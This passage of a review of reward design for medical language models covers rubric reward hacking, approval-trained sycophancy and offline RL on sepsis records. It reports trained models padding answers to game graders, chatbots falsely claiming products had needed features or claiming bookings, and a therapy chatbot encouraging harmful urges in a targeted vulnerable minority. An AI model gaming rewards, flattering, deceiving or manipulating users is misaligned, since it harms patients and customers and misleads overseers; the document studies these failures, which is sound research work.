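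The judges' instructions may have enlarged the reversal, because they required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with that preference, but the judges did not arrive at it independently.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical prompts, with the usual weighted sum as the reward, and tested them on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which played no part in training. The 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, which would look like an improvement if reported alone, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from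 62.5 to 29.5.

In one HealthBench conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." One consensus criterion requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or so long that it distracts the parent from seeking help. The other requires it to either ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency or explain what to do in each likely case. The trained model's answer was 10,890 characters long, about four pages, and failed both criteria.

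In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness did most of its falling in the first 50 of 300 steps, from 55.8 to 35.9, so stopping somewhat early would not have prevented the drop.

The team could also see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by only 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing the answer. This check takes few resources and seems worth running on any rubric before training on it.

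### Length, the grader or the sum?

The answers were four pages long, so length was an obvious possible explanation for the results. To test this, the team retrained the 4-billion-parameter model many times, changing one thing at a time. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
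| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Sum, one criterion on relevance added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
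| Criteria grouped and rewritten | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Grouped and rewritten, criterion on relevance added | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered only about one point of appropriateness. The KL penalty recovered most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model close to its starting point, and coverage improved little.

The choice of test grader does not explain the fall either. The scores in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6-luna, from another company, ranked the models in nearly the same order and also gave the trained model less than half the untrained model's score (14.4 against 33.7). With a grader related to the one used in training, the drop was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size. The smaller drop also shows why a developer should not test a model with a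 close relative of its training grader.

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from RubricHub raised appropriateness above the untrained model's, to 66.3, so the training data was not at fault. The fine-tuned model also covered the HealthBench criteria about as well as any of the reward-trained versions. Each example was the highest-scoring of six candidate answers, so the rubric influenced this model only by selecting among existing answers. However, accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. For a developer who cares mainly about open-ended consultations, this was still the best result in the study, and it needed no reward training.

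### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points across criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with unrelated points. The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as treating an urgent situation as non-urgent, that cancels the group's points.

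For the stroke example, the groups might be the emergency (call an ambulance, name the stroke), the explanation (warning signs, tests) and the communication (diet advice, plain language). The short answer, which is the right one, now scores higher because the first group alone earns it 16 of 30 points, while the long answer earns 14 from the other two.

Grouping also changes what the model gains from a single item. Under the sum, stating that this may be a stroke is always worth 6 ÷ 30 = 0.20. With groups, its expected value is

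(16 ÷ 30) × probability that the answer also recommends an ambulance

if the two are independent. At a probability of 10% this is 0.05, and at 90% it is 0.48. The reward for naming the stroke is small until the model usually gives the advice that should go with it.

ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. In the case of the baby with a fever, the ProRubric model wrote 5,277 characters and met both criteria. But overall, appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. At 8 billion parameters, the ProRubric model scored 45.8 and the untrained model 62.5. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained one, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of the pairs where it picked a winner.

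The repair is incomplete, partly because points still add up across groups. In the paper's example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The 32 criteria are combined into four groups worth 233 points in total, of which recognising the emergency is worth 59. An answer could miss the emergency and still receive about 75% of the reward.

Having the training grader read the whole checklist and give one mark from 1 to 10 worked equally well (36.7) without any grouping, so strict grouping may not be the important part. These versions share one feature, which is that they don't score each item separately and then add up the results.

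Two results suggest that summation isn't the whole explanation. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria would fix the stroke example, since the ambulance criterion would then be worth 30 points, but it didn't improve the trained model. And adding one criterion to the ordinary sum, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points, compared with 8.9 from grouping the unchanged criteria. (The team doesn't count this criterion as part of the remedy, because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check.) Perhaps the trained model often mentions the referral but doesn't make it prominent, which loses no points unless some criterion forbids it. That would also fit Mahmoud's explanation. Rewriting the groups and adding the criterion together gave 43.1, better than either alone, so both explanations probably account for part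 of the fall.

### Charging for sentences that add nothing

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, start from the observation that a rubric score measures only recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Their reward, called FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. It combines the two as a harmonic mean:

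reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer earns 60% of the rubric's points (its recall) and half of its sentences are necessary and correct (its precision). Its reward is 0.55. If the model adds padding that raises recall to 65% but lowers precision to 25%, the reward drops to 0.36.

A grader decides which sentences are necessary by matching each one to the criteria it helps to satisfy. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among its matching sentences. If a model makes the same point in four sentences, each gets a quarter of a unit. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary.

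Ryu's team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Mahmoud's team, also on RubricHub's medical prompts. GPT-5.4 graded the test answers and compared each one with the original model's answer.

| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
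| Sum, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 7.1% of prompts with the weighted sum and 74.1% with FORK, while recall stayed almost the same. FORK's share was the highest of the rewards in the table. The comparison somewhat favours FORK, because GPT-5.4 was told to value correctness and conciseness, which are close to what FORK rewards. Rewarding overall preference directly produced a model that GPT-5.4 preferred nearly as often, but that covered less of the rubric.

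The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding them to the sum barely helped, whereas adding the relevance criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helped a good deal. The relevance criterion's weight may explain the difference. It was worth between a fifth and a half as much as the entire original checklist, so a model could not easily make up for failing it.

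FORK solves a different problem from ProRubric. In the stroke example, if every sentence in both answers is necessary and correct, FORK gives the long answer 0.80 and the short one 0.78. It removes padding, but it doesn't treat the advice to call an ambulance as essential. It also uses the rubric to determine what is necessary, so including a useful warning that the rubric's writer forgot would lower an answer's score. Nobody seems to have tested the two methods together.

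### Finding out when the hacking began

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) try to detect reward hacking rather than fix it. Nobody knows all of a grader's biases, which normally makes it hard to tell when a model began to exploit them, so they added a known bias. Their reward is an ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 whenever the answer has a particular feature, such as self-praise.

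Training a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench this way raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4 when there was no planted bias. With the bonus for self-praise, training lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

The models found some biases faster than others. They learned to exploit a bonus for phrases of blessing by about step 68, but one for self-praise only at about step 460. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones, so rewarding good answers initially discouraged self-praise. If this holds more widely, models will first exploit biases towards features that accompany good answers, such as detail, and these biases are also the hardest to recognise as faults.

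The team then built an agent that reads the training log and compares early answers with late ones. It could see the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. On the three HealthBench runs, it placed the start of the hacking within seven steps of the reference point. Across all six test runs, the average error was 20 steps, mostly because of one run in which the hacking developed gradually. A developer could use such an agent to choose a checkpoint from before the hacking began. But each test run had a single, fairly conspicuous bias, and a real grader is likely to have several subtle ones.

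### Training on one kind of criterion at a time

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, also object to adding all the points together. They divide HealthBench's criteria into five categories: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication. They still add up the points within a category, but each stage of training rewards only one category, so a more complete answer cannot make up for an error during the accuracy stage.

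The gains were small but consistent. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.716, compared with 0.690 for the ordinary sum, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.788, compared with 0.762. Lan's team argues that averaging the categories makes the scores of different answers more alike, which weakens the training signal. They measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined score, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single categories. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels differences in scale, so the smaller variance is at best part of the explanation.

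A bigger concern is that the same model, Qwen3-32B, graded both the training and the main tests. The team's comparison of graders shows how much this can matter. A model trained with rewards from a 4-billion-parameter grader scored 0.85 when that grader tested it, but 0.63 when Qwen3-32B did. Alternating between categories hardly changed these scores (0.84 and 0.66). The gap between the graders' scores is about eight times the gain from the new method. Lan's team also did not compare the answers without a rubric, so their results don't establish whether alternating prevents the loss of quality that the other studies found.

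Language models graded most of the results in all five studies, including every comparison between trained and untrained answers. They are reasonable substitutes for doctors when grading ordinary answers. In a test on physicians' verdicts from HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Mahmoud's three reference models also agreed fairly well with medical experts, but that check used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these graders. The weak grader came within about four points of the reference models in the same check, but most of the apparent improvement it then credited to the model trained against it was wrongly credited.

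## Rewarding the approval of users and raters

An approach older than the rubric is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, without requiring them to explain their choices. People can't read every rollout in a training run, so the developer collects a few thousand choices, or many more, and uses the reward model to score the rollouts.

### How comparisons become a score

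Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = exp(score of A) ÷ [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)] = σ(score of A − score of B)

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer), where σ is the logistic function also used in DPO.

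The 74-year-old who wants more ramipril could get one of two answers. Answer A renews the drug for 90 days and calls the last kidney test normal. Answer B requires a new blood test first, because the last one is 14 months old. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A and both answers start with a score of 0, the formula predicts an even split and the average loss is 0.69. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.50, when A scores log(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39 more than B. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of 11.39 and 10.

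Each choice counts equally, however strongly the rater feels. The gap would still be 1.39 if the 80 raters slightly preferred the convenience of A and the other 20 were kidney specialists who thought A was dangerous. The data also do not show what happened to the patient, and adding raters who know no more than these would not provide that information. A model can also raise its score by changing what raters believe. If it falsely described the kidney test as recent, some of the 20 would probably switch to A.

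### Paid raters and the people who ask

Developers often pay raters to compare answers under written guidelines. Feedback from users is free and comes from the people the advice is for, but it is usually a reaction to a single answer, and most users leave none. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart reaction. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these hearts, and it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

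*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta used trained annotators' choices as the main reward because signals from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. But the annotators' choices were noisy too. In one experiment, a reward model predicted a randomly chosen annotator's preference only about 60% of the time, and 71% of the time on pairs where all three annotators agreed. The annotators were judging how engaging an answer was, which is a matter of taste, so doctors judging a dose might agree more often.

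A common worry is that raters reward sycophancy, meaning unearned flattery or agreement with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three public datasets. The margin was 10.6 percentage points among the crowdworkers of HH-RLHF, 8.6 among the public voters of Chatbot Arena and 1.5 among the annotators of Community Alignment, who came from five countries. Much of this was harmless, because the user was often right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

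Higher stakes did not reliably make raters stricter. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. Developers who want raters to value correction when stakes are high therefore need to test whether they do.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared approval with results in a setting where both are easy to compute. They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the chatbot sees a table of three options with their prices and eight features. The customer needs one particular feature and has to ask the chatbot which options have it. The true utility of the advice is:

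- 0 if the customer chooses nothing,
- −1 if the chosen option lacks the required feature,
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option ÷ the price paid.

In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The shop had two 8K sets, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a $1,010 set with no stated resolution. Buying the $1,438 set would give a utility of 1, and the $1,860 set 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate approval recommended the $1,010 set, falsely presenting it as the cheapest with 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. In another conversation, the chatbot said two sets had 8K resolution when neither did.

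A larger language model played the customers and chose which of two shops' chatbots had given more satisfactory service. This produced 10,000 training comparisons per task. During training, satisfaction rose but utility fell. With PPO, a 7-billion-parameter shopping chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. DPO gave a rating of 0.95 and a utility of −0.51. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern in restaurant and course advice.

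### Showing the rater what happened next

RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) addresses this problem by delaying the rating. After the customer decides, a language model simulates the result, such as whether the new television has 8K resolution, and the rater sees this before choosing between the chatbots. A chatbot's claims can influence what the customer expects but not the simulated result, so a false promise no longer improves its rating. With this change, the PPO chatbot's average utility rose to 0.18, while its average rating was 0.41.

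Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people one shopping task each, with pre-generated chatbot replies. Half saw replies from a chatbot trained on immediate approval, and half from one trained on simulated results. The participants rated the service out of 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret |
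|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated results | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared these chatbots by customer ratings at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to choose the honest one.

Training on simulated results still leaves gaps. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable models at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained this way described the $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer bought it, and a check would confirm that it had adjustable racks. The rater never learns about the cheaper machine, so the omission doesn't lower the chatbot's rating. Showing the rater full information about every option would expose the omission. For a patient, that would mean knowing how each of the other treatments would have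 turned out.

Simulations can also miss harms that develop slowly. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks exponentially as the simulated period grows, but it can shrink slowly. If each month counts for 10% less than the one before, everything after the first six months still carries 53% of the total weight, and everything after two years carries 8%. The simulator also has to account for the relevant facts. If it leaves out the kidney damage a drug can cause, it will show the rater a healthy patient. Using the chatbot's own small model as the simulator lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, but predicting a product's features is far easier than predicting a patient's kidney function.

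The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to medicine, because the models were small and were rewarded only for approval, while a hospital would presumably also reward accuracy. The mechanism still applies, though, because it needs only an adviser who knows more than the rater and a rating given before the result is known, and most medical consultations have both. The patient may also never discover the mistake, whereas a buyer notices the wrong television soon after unpacking it and suffers only the inconvenience of returning it.

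### Harmful advice for the few who reward it

A model usually has little information about a paid rater, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model would learn to use that information. The researchers repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations that simulated users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot began to do so within a few rounds of training.

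The team then made only 2% of the users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice. The background notes described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without such explicit descriptions.

The training formula would predict this, because a model that can tell the two groups apart loses no reward from the majority by exploiting the minority. Such targeting also makes the harm easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations can expect to find two of theirs, and has a 13% chance of finding none. At that proportion, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

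Neither countermeasure worked reliably. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in a booking task where the booking software always failed, the filter only changed the kind of harm. Without it, the chatbot learned to tell customers that it had made the booking. With it, the chatbot stopped lying about this and learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

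Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward bad advice, so the study can't show how often real users reward it. A test with real users found milder harm. Han and colleagues added predicted heart reactions to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on the public, with at least a million prompts for each. The most strongly optimised version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.7% before, and sometimes repeated its farewells while the user was still typing. The model had learned to end conversations because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant one.

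### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

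The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a model's behaviour depends on the relative weight of all its rewards, and the company believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no version trained without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

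Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would be expected to do well in them, just as a model trained on one grader does well when a similar grader tests it. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later described this as the wrong call.

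The company has since promised to treat sycophancy and similar faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an early trial for volunteers. It acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

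### Is approval the main cause of sycophancy?

Sycophancy does not come only from raters' preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after every training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came after a stage that used verifiable rewards, when one model's rate of agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

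This is good evidence that a developer can't remove sycophancy by fixing the preference data alone. It doesn't show that the thumbs-up signal is harmless, because these models learned from prepared pairs of answers, not from a reward built on users' reactions. Automated graders can also contribute to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. A small model trained with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that downplayed them.

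### Patients who insist and clients with a profile

Sycophancy in medical advice is common, whatever causes it. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 diagnostic cases, written as the patient's account. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without reporting any new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one. The rate was 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing.

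Some models accepted diseases that the researchers had invented. Gemma-3-27B did so half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Counting only the beliefs that models adopted from patients understates the problem, because the models also changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations where the patient expressed doubt without suggesting another diagnosis. On exam-style cases, pressure towards a plausible wrong diagnosis lowered every model's accuracy by at least 11 percentage points, and the two commercial models lost about 12 points each.

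Medical training made Gemma less likely to change its leading diagnosis in conversations with a plausible wrong suggestion. The medical version, MedGemma, did so in 48% of these conversations, compared with 79% for the general version. It isn't clear from the experiment which part of the medical training made the difference. The patients were simulated, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning.

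*The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested AI agents on financial tasks and found that information about the user's preferences distorted their answers more than the user's direct contradiction did. The models seldom acknowledged this influence. Outside finance, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Leaving the profile out is not a general solution, because a financial adviser can't do the job without knowing the client's circumstances.

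### Whose approval counts

A further difficulty in medicine is that several parties may have a claim to approve a recommendation, and they can want different things even when all of them are well informed. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, gives the example of a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week and has no warning signs. Guidelines advise against an MRI scan, which is costly and more likely to produce a false alarm than a useful finding. But a model might recommend one if it were tuned to protect the doctor from a lawsuit or to increase the income of a hospital that charges for each scan.

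A reward model would turn this conflict into a single number. Suppose 70% of patients, 60% of hospital staff and 10% of insurers' reviewers prefer an answer that recommends the scan over one that recommends waiting. With equal numbers of raters from each group, 47% prefer the scan, and its Bradley–Terry score is 0.13 below that of waiting. Without the insurers' reviewers, 65% prefer the scan, and its score is 0.62 above. Whoever recruits the raters therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the model recommends the scan. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and computer scientist, similarly argues in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) that human feedback determines whose perspective a clinical system puts first.

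Making the patient the only judge doesn't settle the matter either. Wachter imagines an Alzheimer's drug that delays decline by several months and costs $250,000 a year. A model that recommends whatever might help the individual would always recommend it, and society would have to pay. If the model weighed the cost, critics would soon accuse it of running "AI death panels".

Disputes of this kind have already reached the courts, though over predictive tools rather than chatbots. Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, report that patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors to predict when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using the tool in coverage decisions. Owens and Bettelheim also mention a hospital algorithm based on spending, which could pass over high-risk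 Black patients who needed more care.

According to Owens and Bettelheim, Wachter proposes that these tools give clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. For the man with back pain, the tool could list the cost of a scan and the chance of a false alarm beside the small risk of waiting. This would show the disagreement to the people who have to resolve it. However, somebody still has to decide which options to include, and if clinicians' approval of the lists becomes the reward, the model will learn to write lists that clinicians like. The proposal also requires a person to choose among the options. A system that renews prescriptions without review has to act on one answer, so its developer must decide in advance whose preference that answer should follow.

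## Learning from records of past decisions, and estimating the result from the same records

Hospitals have recorded millions of decisions, along with what happened to the patients afterwards. A reward built from these records can reflect real outcomes instead of a grader's or a user's opinion. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of such records. The policy isn't used on patients during training, so training can't hurt them, but the records don't show what would have happened to a patient if the doctor had chosen differently.

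Developers trained most of the systems in this section from scratch rather than by refining a language model. These systems are usually small networks that take in measurements such as blood pressure and choose a dose. They are relevant because a language model trained on the same records would have the same problems. The developer has to build a reward from whatever the hospital wrote down, then use the same records to estimate the results of a policy that no doctor has followed.

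### From patient records to a policy

The developer first divides each hospital stay into time steps. At each step, the state is the available measurements, the action is the treatment the doctor gave, and the reward is a number computed from what happened next.

Training can begin by fitting a model to the doctors' choices, so that it gives the probability of each treatment in each state. This is imitation, much like supervised fine-tuning. The software also estimates the value q of each action, which is the total reward to expect if the patient gets that treatment now and the policy makes the later decisions. It then moves the policy towards actions with higher values while holding it near the doctors' behaviour. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critical review of the field, give a widely used objective:

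average over recorded states of [Σ π(action) × q(state, action) − τ × KL(π ‖ doctors' policy)]

This has the same form as the KL-penalised objective for language models, with the doctors in place of the starting model and τ in place of β. If doctors never gave a treatment in some state, the policy cannot recommend it there.

The restriction is necessary because rare treatments can look excellent by luck. Suppose a patient's survival chance is 80% whatever the dose, and doctors gave one unusual dose to only two such patients. There is a 64% chance that both survived and the dose looks perfect. With five such doses, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 99.4%, and a policy that picks the highest value will choose one that does. Some algorithms address this problem without a KL term. Conservative Q-learning is designed to underestimate values, and batch-constrained Q-learning limits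 the choice to actions similar to those in the records.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but don't agree on how to choose the doses.

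The team used a public database of intensive-care records, divided into four-hour steps. They grouped patients' measurements into clusters and treated each cluster as one state. They split the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, giving 25 actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and zero at every step before the last. Using the same kind of records, they estimated that the policy's choices were on average better than the doctors'.

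Criticism soon followed, including a 2019 paper by Jeter and colleagues that Luo's team cites. When Luo's team rebuilt the dataset, they removed the measurement of how much fluid the patient received during the current step, because that amount is part of the action the policy is supposed to choose. They also excluded patients with gaps in their records, because the original processing treated the steps on either side of a gap as consecutive. Finally, they replaced survival at 90 days with survival to the end of the hospital stay, which depends more directly on the doses.

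The more basic dispute is over the claim that the policy was better than the doctors, because nobody had treated a patient with it.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Each record contains the outcome of the treatment that the patient received, not of the one that the policy would have chosen. Estimating a new policy's results from such records is called off-policy evaluation. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. The weight of a record is

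weight = product over all steps of (policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ doctors' probability of it)

The AI Clinician's team used a version called weighted importance sampling:

estimated value = Σ(weight × total reward) ÷ Σ weight

If the policy gives a drug 80% of the time and doctors gave it 40% of the time, a one-step record with the drug gets a weight of 2 (0.8 ÷ 0.4), and one without it gets a weight of 1/3 (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

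The estimate becomes less reliable when there are several steps, because fewer records match the policy at every step. Suppose a policy always recommends one particular action, and doctors chose that action 25% of the time at each of five steps. The chance that a record matches the policy throughout is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, so about 10 of 10,000 records match. The other 9,990 have a weight of zero. If eight of the ten matching patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. A 72-hour stay in four-hour steps has 18 decisions, and at the same rate of agreement one record in 69 billion would match.

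A policy that spreads its probability over several actions leaves fewer records with a weight of zero, but a handful can still dominate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ weight)² ÷ Σ weight²

If one record has a weight of 1,000 and another 1,000 records have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

The doctors' probabilities are also estimates. If the model of doctors' behaviour puts the chance of an action at 5% when it was 10%, the weight doubles, and five such errors in a row multiply it by 32. Luo and colleagues found that the model tended to be least accurate for the unlikely actions that produce large weights.

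An alternative, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a separate model to predict the total reward a fixed policy would earn. It does not need any one patient's record to match the policy from beginning to end, because it can combine steps from different patients. But its predictions may be wrong for treatments that doctors rarely gave. A cruder approach, direct evaluation, reuses the value estimates from the policy's training. These are likely to be too high, because the policy chose actions for their high estimates.

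Luo's team tested how far such estimates can be trusted. They ran 17,550 evaluations on the sepsis records, covering ten policies, nine measures, 13 groups of patients and three rewards. Some of the policies were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random, and should never beat doctors.

With one of the rewards, the doctors' actual decisions averaged −4.39, where higher is better. Weighted importance sampling gave random doses a score of −3.84, better than the doctors and three of the four reinforcement learning policies. A "doubly robust" method, which combines importance sampling with a value model, gave −0.19 to a policy of giving every patient the highest dose of both drugs, the second-best score of the ten. The results also changed with the reward. When the reward was survival alone, the trained policies generally beat the naive ones, but when it was based on organ failure,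 a model that imitated doctors came out ahead more often than any of them.

These results come from a single dataset, but they show that a policy's having a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions is weak evidence that it would treat patients better. A developer can easily test an estimator by using it to evaluate a policy that is obviously bad.

### Retraining with penalties for dangerous doses

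Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, retrained the AI Clinician to avoid particular mistakes. Komorowski was a member of the team. They defined four dangerous decisions:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
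- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of low fluid volume
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much fluid.

Doctors made one of these decisions at about 2.2% of the 984,269 recorded time points. The original AI Clinician recommended them about 6% less often than doctors did. The team then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each one, an amount chosen by trial and error, and the retrained model recommended them 12% less often than doctors did.

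This is a modest improvement for decisions that the team considers obviously dangerous, because the retrained model still recommended them 18,929 times. A developer can also block forbidden actions when the system is in use. The stroke study described below did this, and the block caught every recommendation that broke the study's guidelines, about 6% of all recommendations.

However, the value of a block depends on the definition behind it. By the first definition, doctors left low blood pressure untreated in 53.7% of the cases where the definition could apply. These patients were often less ill than others, so some doctors may have decided that the patients could tolerate it. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data, and that doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages.

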